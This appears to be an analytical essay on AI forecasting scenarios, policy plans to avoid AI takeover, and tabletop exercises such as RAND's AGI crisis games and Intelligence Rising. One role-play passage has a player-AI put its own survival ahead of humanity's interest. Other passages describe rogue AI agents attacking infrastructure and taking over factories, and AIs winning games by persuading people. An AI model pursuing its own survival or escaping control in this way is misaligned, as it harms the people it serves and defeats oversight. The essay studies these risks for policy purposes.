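|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
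| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks a worldwide halt for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The authors are sympathetic to Plan S, a complete halt, and think it might be better than their own Plan A. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to break down within a decade or so, with less progress on alignment than Plan A would have made by then.

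The authors disagree widely about how much Plan A would help. Kokotajlo gives humanity a 10% chance of avoiding takeover in a race, and Ryan Greenblatt gives it 55%. Under Plan A, the individual estimates all fall between 70% and 81%. So Kokotajlo thinks the plan would improve the odds by at least 60 percentage points, and Greenblatt thinks by no more than 26. They can recommend the same plan because either gain would be large. A reader who expected a gain of only one or two points might reasonably decide that the plan wasn't worth carrying out.

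### Which parts are predictions

AI Futures Project presents carrying out Plan A as a recommendation and the effects shown as predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains this distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they have a reason to.

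This is a sensible rule, and it makes China's acceptance of the deal a prediction that critics can challenge. But parts of the story don't fit it. The American government pays every adult a dividend from the AI economy, which rises from $45,000 a year in 2032 to about $1 million by 2035. People in other countries receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors don't think this is fair and describe it as "a concession to political reality", so treating the whole story as advice would mean copying something they dislike.

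The happy ending is also less likely than the word "prediction" suggests. The deal lasts from 2029 to 2040, but the project's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that such a deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future. His figure covers clumsy attempts as well as good ones, so a competent government could hope for better. Even so, *AI 2040* shows one of the better results of its plan. An official who wants to know what she is likely to get should look at the supplement's table before the story. (Confounding may also inflate the 72%, since a government willing to try Plan A would probably be more careful than most.)

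### Who chooses, and when

The fork in 2029 is much closer to what Dai and Huang wanted than anything in *AI 2027*. It has a named actor, a date, several options and an estimate of how the outcomes differ. The story includes other choices too.

| Date in the story | Who chooses | The choice | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress | Passes a transparency law | Little, since the race continues |
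| 2028 | Candidates and voters | Which plan to campaign on, and whom to elect | The winner carries out the plan he or she argued for |
| 2029 | The President | Proposes a deal to China | Whether Plan A can begin |
| 2029 | Both governments | Admit each other's inspectors | In Plan C, the talks fail over this |
| 2029 | Other governments | Join the Consortium | Whether the deal covers the whole chip supply chain |
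| 2035 | The Consortium | Pauses at the level of top human experts | How much time there is to solve alignment |
| 2040 | Regulators | Loosen the limits | When superintelligence arrives |

The dates in *AI 2040* may be too late. It assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, which was Larsen's median. But Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and by November the whole team thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. If they are right, the current President will make the important choice before voters can influence it in the 2028 election. *AI 2040* does recommend that governments start soon, whatever the dates in its story, but a reader who planned around the 2028 election because of its importance in the scenario could easily miss her chance to influence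 that choice.

Readers also learn more about why the President's choice matters than about how to influence it. The best clue to how is that, after the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. He evidently thinks an accident can change what governments do, though mostly towards something other than his plan.

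### What four readers can take from it

US officials get the most from *AI 2040*, which AI Futures Project describes as illustrating its recommendation to American policymakers. Alexander says the writers moved a discussion of how to divide up the galaxies out of the main text because they feared it would put such readers off. Two months after publication, they added a one-page summary that recommends tracking AI chips, enforcing existing export controls, funding verification research, hiring AI experts into government and requiring more transparency from AI companies. AI Futures Project also has a wishlist of smaller policies, such as limiting how much more capable a company's internal models can be than the ones it sells.

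She could also use Lifland's estimates to decide where to spend her time. He estimates that the chance of avoiding takeover is 47 percentage points higher under Plan A than in a race, and 20 points higher under domestic regulation. Assuming that either would replace a race, domestic regulation is the better use of her time if she can raise the probability of domestic regulation more than 2.35 times as much as she could raise the probability of Plan A. This seems plausible, since she is on a congressional committee and has never met a Chinese diplomat.

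Kokotajlo now thinks that domestic regulation should come first. He told Lawfare that one possible regret about *AI 2040* is that almost nothing important happens in it until the deal with China. He thinks China is more likely to agree once America has a good version of the rules at home. In August 2026 the team published tentative options, including a temporary pause and a requirement that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. At the Senate hearing, he suggested cutting the share that leading companies spend on AI research from about half to roughly 10%. An official who has read only the original scenario would miss this advice, although it is probably the most practical the team has given.

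An employee of an AI company can start work on verification now. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said he wants technical people to build verification devices, equipment that limits a data centre to running existing models, and auditing tools that protect private information. He thinks companies should set up divisions for this. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, according to the interview's summary. The task is specific, and the reason for it is that the President can't choose a verified deal in 2029 if nobody has built the means of verification.

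Plan A gives citizens a way to judge candidates. Alexander says that Kokotajlo intends the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician promises a job retraining programme or a ban on data centres, voters can ask where that leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. This comparison is more useful to them than anything in *AI 2027*, but it only helps if at least one candidate has a serious answer. Plan A's story assumes that AI will be the biggest issue of the election and leaves open who wins, so voters learn little about what would make a candidate adopt the plan.

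The plan has less to offer officials in other countries. Alexander compares their governments to observers who sort of vote but not really, and says that including them isn't strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI alone. Under the deal, America gets 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and everyone else shares 45%, most of it going to nuclear powers and to countries that have data centres or make chips. An official in Nairobi or Lisbon might therefore conclude that her country should build a data centre before the negotiations start. If enough countries did this, there would be more sites to inspect. A Canadian official would want to know what Canada would receive for hosting Chinese data centres that America plans to seize in a crisis.

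### Whether either government would agree

The most common objections to Plan A are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz lists both among the top criticisms. Friedman gives the most thorough version in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

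Friedman accepts that the United States and China could both fear losing control of AI, but they would still disagree about who keeps the lead. Plan A attracts China by publishing the algorithms and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. China would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment. Inspections would not resolve this disagreement, because they only check whether a country is keeping a deal it has already made.

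Whether a deal is possible depends on how dangerous the President thinks a race would be. If he thinks America has a 75% chance of losing control of its own AI, as Lifland's figures imply, a six-month lead over China is worth very little and he could give it up in a deal, but if he thinks the chance is 2%, the lead may be his country's greatest asset. The authors expect leaders to agree with them as the danger becomes obvious. Friedman replies that China's leaders could understand the risk and still prefer a weaker AI industry that the Party controls to a stronger one that foreigners inspect.

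There is some evidence that China's leaders take the risk seriously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for global governance based on consensus. But the speech commits him to much less than opening China's data centres to American inspectors would.

Friedman also thinks the plan assumes each country would gain the other's strengths. It has America directing its industry as China does, even though Congress, the courts and private owners would all have a say, and China becoming as open to auditors as an American company. He criticises the plan's treatment of third countries, since Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all control parts of the chip supply chain and would bargain for something in return. He also thinks putting data centres where a rival can easily seize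 them could encourage a first strike or a panicked response to a false alarm.

His most damaging point is about verification, the weakness that scenario scrutiny had already uncovered. By the project's own assessment, work on several essential systems hasn't started or isn't on track, yet in the story nearly all of the world's AI computing power is accounted for within about three years. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready, but even if he is right, somebody has to start the work in time.

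The authors accept much of the pessimism about politics. "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good," Kokotajlo told Axios, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair answer if the plan serves as a standard for comparing other plans, but it is less helpful to an official who can get only one proposal onto the President's desk this year. Friedman would have her begin with crisis hotlines, shared tests for the most dangerous abilities and limited visits to civilian data centres. The authors have since moved somewhat towards a gradual approach by favouring domestic rules first.

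The AI policy commentator Séb Krier objected to Plan A's scenario format, arguing that a scenario locks in its assumptions and looks more coherent than it is. He also argued that a state that enforces transparency might gain dangerous powers. The authors replied that Plan A spreads power and doesn't nationalise any company. They added that the government already has strong powers over AI companies, and that transparency would let the public see how it uses them. They later softened their tone and withdrew two claims.

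A reader of the launch post thought *AI 2040* had left out the obvious move for a populist president, taking over the AI companies. Plan B does merge the major American companies into one project under the President's control, but he uses it to fight China. None of the five plans combines a government takeover with a deal, and the reader doubted that any government would sign a deal while leaving superintelligence in private hands.

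Richard Ngo, another critic, thinks that by writing so much about the race with China, the authors strengthen the idea that there is a race to win. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, and that the team wrote that way because policymakers in Washington already think in those terms.

The economic forecasts drew some of the strongest disbelief. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, which James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called close to "science fantasy". The authors had predicted that readers would get stuck on details like this. A President could decide to slow down AI without believing the growth figure, but a treasury planning to pay the dividend would need the figure to be roughly right.

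Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming soon has a better reason to reject the plan. Mowshowitz expects it soon, but he says people who don't should absolutely not want Plan A, and should say so plainly. One of Alexander's readers wanted an explanation of what would happen if AI stopped speeding up its own development. In that case, governments would have bound themselves to a worldwide inspection regime for a danger that never came. Verification research and government expertise would still be useful, so they are the safest parts of the plan for a sceptic to adopt.

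### Two other futures to aim for

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, wanted people to consider futures that don't begin with a race to AGI. Its *AI Pathways*, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, describes two such futures, both running to 2035. In "Tool AI", people build powerful systems that assist them without acting on their own, and get many of the benefits they had hoped for from AGI. In "d/acc", an idea associated with Buterin, progress is decentralised and favours defensive technology. Buterin contributed to the "d/acc" scenario and Saffron Huang to "Tool AI", though neither necessarily endorses the result.

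Foresight Institute doesn't say which future is better. It suggests that policymakers consider how their proposals would adapt to each one, and that funders look for places where money would make a difference. It also asks readers which future they would most like to bring about and what they could do today to help. Huang had wanted *AI 2027* to help answer the second question. A citizen who dislikes every plan in *AI 2040* may be glad to see other futures, but she still has to find out who could bring them about. Metaculus has published forecasting questions about milestones in both of Foresight's scenarios, so she can at least follow whether the world is heading towards either.

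Nearly all the experts interviewed for the project preferred Tool AI, at least for the near term. This surprised a commenter, because only one of 39 people in his survey of the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban AI agents. The launch post's author replied that people seem to see Tool AI mostly as an interim arrangement that leaves the option of building AGI once society is better prepared. Like Plan A, it would delay the most dangerous systems while people benefit from safer ones. But a company or country that keeps to tools could lose customers to one that sells agents. An official who wants Tool AI would therefore need a way to check what rivals are building, and might end up asking for the same inspectors as Plan A.

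## Exercises in which participants make the decisions

*AI 2040* assumes that China would accept the American deal. In a tabletop exercise, somebody else plays China and can refuse it. An official who plays the President has to choose before she knows the outcome, and may then find out what her choice led to. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), written by the developers of an early AI game, suggests that this could help people to "identify critical decision points". Dai and Huang wanted something similar from *AI 2027*.

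### How an exercise runs

AI Futures Project ran games while writing *AI 2027*, and other groups now play a version based on the story. It starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* run by Ω Labs, a community space, has roles for the US government, the leaders and safety team of the top AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and decides what happens when players' actions conflict or might fail, rolling dice if the outcome is genuinely uncertain.

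Dice rolls can also determine the AI's values. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a session that AI Futures Project facilitated. The values he rolled weren't evil, but he had to choose the AI's survival whenever it conflicted with what was right for humanity.

Intelligence Rising, a game by researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State, has more formal rules. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which two teams play governments and two play technology companies. The teams commit to their actions without knowing what the others will do, and the facilitator then works out the results together. Each team can take only two policy actions a turn. It also divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows the advances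 that each new kind of AI depends on. A round covers two years, and a game takes about four hours.

The two-action limit is a good rule for officials to practise under. CFG advised governments to adopt all twenty of its policies, but a player who can take only two actions has to decide which policies she needs first.

The RAND Corporation's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter, and players don't need to prepare. In the format described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the President on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. A second briefing describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. In the debrief, the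 facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response. Some groups also work backwards to identify what someone could have done before the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts use the notes to list the judgements, capabilities and plans that players needed.

RAND writes the crisis in advance, so the players' recommendations in the first turn don't determine what happens in the second. Players can learn what information and preparations they would want in a crisis, but not what their choices would lead to. To learn that, they need a game with adjudication, like the other two.

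### Two Moonshots and a robot insurgency

By the time RAND published its first results, it had run 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios. Girven, who works on the exercises, says that policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders had spent more than 1,400 hours playing them. That is about 13 people per two-hour exercise. RAND now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

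RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Players discussed investing in AI companies, relaxing energy regulations and giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

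Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, found that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Someone who means an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person might expect its effects to take years to spread, while someone thinking of an AI that can rapidly make itself superhuman might think the government has weeks. Players who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

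Players also disagreed about which danger was worse. Those more afraid of falling behind China wanted to hold China back or speed America up. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The players may well have arrived with those opinions, so the result doesn't show that the exercise changed anyone's advice. But it does identify a disagreement officials could work on before a crisis. They could agree now on what a company would have to demonstrate before the government treated its system as AGI, and hire people who can check the company's claims. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

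The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times, begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out, have spread around the world and are taking over factories. In the first turn, the responses players wanted depended on whom they suspected.

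| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Nothing, since it would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks to stop it spreading | Rapid cooperation |

Players thought these responses were mutually exclusive, because America could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Finding out who was behind the attack would therefore be very valuable. The players also looked for options that would make sense whoever was responsible, and chose to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots.

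All four groups also wanted a way to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, backups for critical infrastructure, and a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. Officials can start on all of these before any crisis, and most would be useful after an ordinary cyberattack. The scenario was less helpful for deciding what the public should do. In both groups that discussed this, some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck systems the country needed.

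Smith and colleagues plan to run the crisis again with some of these capabilities already in place, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. That would test a policy better than reading *AI 2027* does, because they could change one thing and see whether players do better. They would need many groups of players, though, since one group may be more skilled than another.

### Lie detectors and a cautious China

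A player's idea can change which options other players have, as happened when lie detectors came up in one of AI Futures Project's games. Kokotajlo explained in *forecasts vs. fiction* that each country could question the other's leaders every day about whether any of their people were violating a treaty, or even thinking about it. A government could then cheat only if its own chain of command didn't notice, so a treaty that had been too risky to sign became possible.

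AI Futures Project has also varied which government takes the danger seriously. In a version resembling Plan A, the American government was much more worried and competent than the designers expect it to be in reality. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another version, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and the AIs won easily. America had more computing power and more influence abroad, and China had nothing to offer America in return for stopping.

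If that result is right, a campaigner who can influence only one government should focus on the US government. But it comes from one game of each kind, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. It might have ended differently if it had started two years earlier.

### What 43 games of Intelligence Rising found

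Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling nearly 200 hours. In these games, races to build advanced AI tended to be destabilising, and cooperation between countries was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was very important, companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments', and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

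A minister could conclude from this that signing an agreement is not enough, and that she should also plan for what might break it. How much weight she gives this advice should depend on its source. An expert in eliciting judgements questioned the game's three senior facilitators, so the findings are their own conclusions from games they had run. The facilitators had designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching, and one of its aims is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

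The designers also put every team in conditions that resemble a race. The games can therefore provide some evidence about how people act in a race, but none about whether one will happen. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to reckless use of AI.

### How much a game can prove

Much of what happens in a game depends on the umpire. The lie detectors worked because the *AI 2027* team thought a very capable AI could probably build them. If the team had decided otherwise, there would have been no new treaty and no coup. In the game with the cautious China, AIs gained a lot of their power by persuading people, and at least one player doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive.

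Suppose the umpire, Reality, gives treaty inspectors a 70% chance of catching a cheat and rolls dice to decide whether they do. Over a thousand games, the inspectors will catch about 70% of cheats, which only repeats the umpire's initial estimate. The statistics that Harms wanted Kokotajlo to compile would have the same weakness. If nearly every game ended in disaster whatever the players tried, that might be because little can be done, or because the people running the games believe that little can be done.

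Organisers can reduce this problem by using a separate team of adjudicators, called a white cell, as some wargames do, so that players don't have to trust one facilitator. AI Futures Project could also have sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor umpire the same scenario, and see which results still occur. But umpires can't fix the difficulty that Adler noticed when he played the AI. He thought a real superintelligence would make better plans than his, so a game that humans win could give too optimistic a forecast.

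RAND's scenario writers also influence the results, even when they don't adjudicate. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to know who had carried out the attack, but in RAND's scenario nobody could tell. The useful finding is how much the groups' plans depended on who was responsible.

The players are rarely the people who would decide in a real crisis. Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency games, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials. Some players had held the kind of job they were playing, but RAND told everyone that they didn't have to act like anyone who had held the job. So the games are better evidence of what sensible people would want in a crisis than of what a particular President would do. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later exercises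 on an AI-designed virus had 119 participants over ten games, including senior officials. The larger number helps, but these players still face no consequences for bad advice.

Practising the President's choices isn't much use to most people. The *AGI × Animals Wargame* adapted the *AI 2027* exercise for the animal welfare movement. Its organisers invited people who could influence the movement's direction and gave them roles that matched their expertise, including advocates, funders and companies developing alternatives to meat. A funder who plays a funder can practise a decision she may have to make.

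A few games are also weak evidence of what usually happens. In a set of four games, a response with an even chance of coming up in each one will come up in all four about 6% of the time. Analysts who look through their notes for 30 such responses should expect to find about two that every group mentioned, just by luck. Players may also overestimate the likelihood of a future they have just spent hours acting out, for the same reason that readers may do so with one they have vividly imagined.

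These objections are serious when someone uses a game to predict the future, but they matter much less when the aim is to find ideas or flaws, because one game can be enough. One mention of lie detectors was enough to start the *AI 2027* team thinking about them, and Japan's planners needed only one game to learn that their fleet could be ambushed at Midway. Judging whether lie detectors would work, or how likely an ambush was, takes other evidence. Girven says RAND's goal is preparedness, not prediction, which is the right claim to make for these exercises.

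### Whether players do anything differently afterwards

None of the three groups appears to have published measurements of players' views before and after a game, or of what players did afterwards. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Intelligence Rising began, is the closest to doing so. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, organisers survey participants before and after playing and will publish the results shortly. In their 2025 paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also described the evaluations as forthcoming.

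RAND asks players to look back on their first response, but players who say they would now act differently have also just learned who the attacker was. Adler's title reports a change in his thinking, but he is only one person, and he already believed that nobody knows how to make AI systems behave as people want.

Even when the Intelligence Rising surveys come out, they may not show whether the game helps players make better decisions. One of the game's aims is to make transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, so a survey could show only that players left more worried. Researchers would learn more by asking officials which of five preparations they would pay for, then checking months later what they had done.

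RAND has run enough games that it could test whether playing one adds anything to reading the briefings. It could invite 200 officials, choose half of them at random to play Two Moonshots, and give the others the same briefings on paper. If both groups later supported the same preparations and did equally little about them, that would suggest the two hours of play had added nothing.

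## What officials have done with forecasts and scenarios

An interview can establish that an official read a forecast, a transcript can show that she cited it, and a planning document can show that she used it in planning. Showing that the forecast changed her decision is much harder, because it requires knowing what she would have decided without it.

The public record can understate or overstate how much a story influenced a policy. A minister who changes a policy after reading a frightening story may credit her own department's analysis instead, while another may cite the story to support a policy he has wanted for years.

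### Readers of *AI 2027* in government

Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, and he mentioned it in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and leave Americans "enslaved" to its AI.

In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the critic takes Vance's answer, "I don't know", as a sign that the scenario failed completely. Gyges thinks most readers come away worried about losing to China, because the race drives the plot. A commenter replied that people in Washington already saw every new technology as a contest with China, so it was a big achievement that Vance hadn't dismissed a pause at once. Settling this would require knowing what Vance thought before he read the scenario. In February 2025,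 two months before it was published, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Compared with that, "I don't know" may be a small step towards caution, though he was answering a different question.

About a year later, Vance held a conference call with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology chiefs after Mythos, a new Anthropic model, found and exploited security flaws by itself, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. In July 2026, Axios wrote that the Trump administration had only just come around to AI safety. Mythos is enough to explain the call. Vance may have grasped the model's importance sooner because he had read a story about AI systems that hack, but nobody outside his office can tell whether he did.

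In Britain, according to Hansard (2026), the record of Parliament's debates, Lord Pitkeathley asked in the House of Lords on 22 January 2026 how the government was preparing for "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027". The minister, Lord Leong, described the work of the government's AI Security Institute and didn't mention the scenario. Ministers evidently cite forecasts too, though doing so doesn't commit them to any action. Hansard shows that on 3 February Lord Leong told the House that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

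Politicians can also get alarming stories about AI from fiction. At a congressional hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned against letting China dominate AGI. He played a clip from *The Matrix* and said the "nightmare scenario" should be a wake-up call (US Congress, 2025). Representative Dusty Johnson, quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Frightened members may want to act, but they need more than fear to decide what to do.

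The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the harshest critics of *AI 2027*, makes the boldest claim about its influence. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argues that America has built its entire national policy around the idea that AGI is imminent, and that many of the scenario's talking points have reached Washington. If he is right, the scenario helped change national policy. But he doesn't name any decision that it changed, and American officials were worried about Chinese technology long before 2025.

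Marcus also reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when the scenario's authors moved their dates later. An official who had repeated the original date would understandably feel let down, but one who stopped paying attention then would have missed the authors' later move back towards 2027.

### How departments have used the UK scenarios

There is better evidence that officials have used the UK government's scenarios in planning, which goes further than a question in the House of Lords. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the first set to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. The health department, for example, used a version that left out the two futures with slow progress.

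GO-Science has advantages that *AI 2027* lacks. It is part of the government, its head is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and its staff offer departments briefings, workshops and guidance. It hopes that departments planning for 2030 will use the new scenarios as a shared baseline.

However, this account of the scenarios' success comes from the office that produced them, and a department can test a policy without changing it. A test that changes nothing can still be worth running if it could have changed the policy, but if tests never change any policy, they probably had little chance of doing so. If each test had a 10% chance of changing a policy, there would be only about a 4% chance that 30 tests changed none. GO-Science could learn a lot by asking each team to write down its plan before and after the test and counting how many plans changed.

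### Experiments on planning with scenarios

In a 2013 experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf compared scenario planning with traditional strategic planning tools. They found that scenario planning improved decision quality and did more to reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain instead of a loss.

In a study published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked working experts to judge long-range investments. Using scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. Their opinion of an investment depended on how well it would do in the scenario they had just considered, and after using several scenarios they preferred more flexible investments.

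If officials react in the same way, their choices will depend heavily on how many scenarios they read. An official who reads only *AI 2027* will tend to favour whatever would work in that story, however likely it is. One who works through all five GO-Science futures will tend to favour flexible plans, such as building the capacity to respond. Flexible plans are often sensible, but they would be a mistake for an official with good evidence that a takeoff was coming.

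According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), the evidence that scenario planning counters biases such as tunnel vision is mixed. The paper adds that public bodies and smaller organisations do structured scenario planning infrequently because it usually takes a dedicated team.

### Why intelligence agencies made little use of crowd forecasts

America's intelligence agencies had dedicated teams but made little use of the forecasts. In 2010 they launched a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on the outcomes of world events. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts before the funding ended in 2020. The agencies also paid for a forecasting competition from 2010 to 2015. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, identified the best forecasters and gave their answers more weight.

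Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that both projects were often more accurate than traditional intelligence analysis. Yet analysts cited them in only about two finished reports a year. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* disputes the accuracy claim because people using the market could give precise numbers, whereas analysts writing ordinary reports could not and were under far more pressure to account for their judgements. If the market wasn't more accurate, it is less surprising that analysts rarely cited it.

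Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who knew the projects, in jobs ranging from regional analyst to National Security Advisor.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible, and analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers couldn't act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy or value | 48% | Analysts and officials didn't know the forecasts' record |
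| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try new tools |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

These percentages are less precise than they look. The researchers asked how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, then inferred the obstacles from the answers. They counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of the three researchers thought it was related. The interviewees' opinions about what went wrong could also be mistaken.

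Several of the interviewees' explanations would also apply to AI scenarios. One said that most high-stakes choices in foreign policy don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another thought the forecasting tools made intelligence analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Forecasters could have reduced this problem by asking officials how high a probability would have to be to change their decisions, and writing questions around those figures.

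Nobody inside the agencies was permanently responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took responsibility for the market, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch it, which decided that running a permanent service was outside its mandate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* also largely blames internal politics for the failure of attempts to bring forecasting into intelligence work. *AI 2027* is in an even weaker position because its authors don't work for the government.

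Some staff had reasons to dislike the forecasts whatever they predicted. The market gave junior analysts' opinions the same weight as their managers', and a record of numerical forecasts would have shown who had been wrong. AI forecasts can also be unwelcome because of what they predict, especially to a government counting on AI for economic growth. In the January debate in the Lords, Earl Russell asked how the government would keep meaningful human control over autonomous AI. Lord Leong replied that progress had never been free of risk, and spoke about £500 million for British AI capabilities and the country's success in attracting investment.

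Forecasts can also reach officials when they aren't looking for advice. One interviewee thought it generally takes a disaster on the scale of 9/11 to make people look for other sources. Vance's call to the technology chiefs fits this pattern on a smaller scale. But by the time an event has everyone's attention, it may be too late to start preparations that take years.

Scenarios also go out of date. GO-Science produced its first set in 2023 and published the next in June 2026. Abdelwahed and colleagues want to make updates faster with Polyscene, a program that generates scenarios from a model of what each actor wants and can do. An analyst can run it again whenever conditions change, though a minister would still need time to read the new scenarios. Starting from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021, Polyscene produced scenarios in which five of the 15 possible pairs went to war.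 These included all three wars that had broken out among those countries by January 2026. The researchers published the model after those wars, so this is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

Scenarios have an advantage over crowd forecasts because they explain their reasoning. An interviewee said that officials struggled to interpret the market's probabilities because it didn't supply the reasoning behind them. *AI 2027* explains its reasoning at length and presents it as a story, which may be why a Vice President read it.

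Agencies can use forecasts when they organise themselves to do so. CNAS (2017), a national security think tank, describes how the State Department's narcotics and law enforcement bureau used forecasting tournaments. CNAS says that policymakers need agencies flexible enough to respond when predictions change, and a system for judging how good or bad each predicted outcome would be. Without that system, officials can't tell which option a forecast favours.

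### Whether scenarios influence officials slowly

A defender of scenarios could say that officials rarely change a policy right after reading something. A scenario might persuade them that an option is worth considering, and they might choose it years later when an event forces a decision.

The best-known example is the oil company Shell, whose planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that ranged from oil-producing countries restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. By the time of the 1973 oil embargo, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption in a scenario. This is a good reason to think they understood the embargo sooner, but on its own it doesn't show what they did differently. Companies whose scenarios proved useless also have less reason to talk about them.

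Research on governments partly supports the defender. Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro's 2009 review of scenario planning in public policy found that governments mostly used it early in policymaking, to identify and frame problems, and much less to design policies or choose between them. So scenarios may well affect what officials discuss, but that doesn't mean they improve the eventual decisions.

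Politicians are discussing more drastic options for AI than they used to. On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. More than 125 British lawmakers support a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026). The OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI until regulations are in place.

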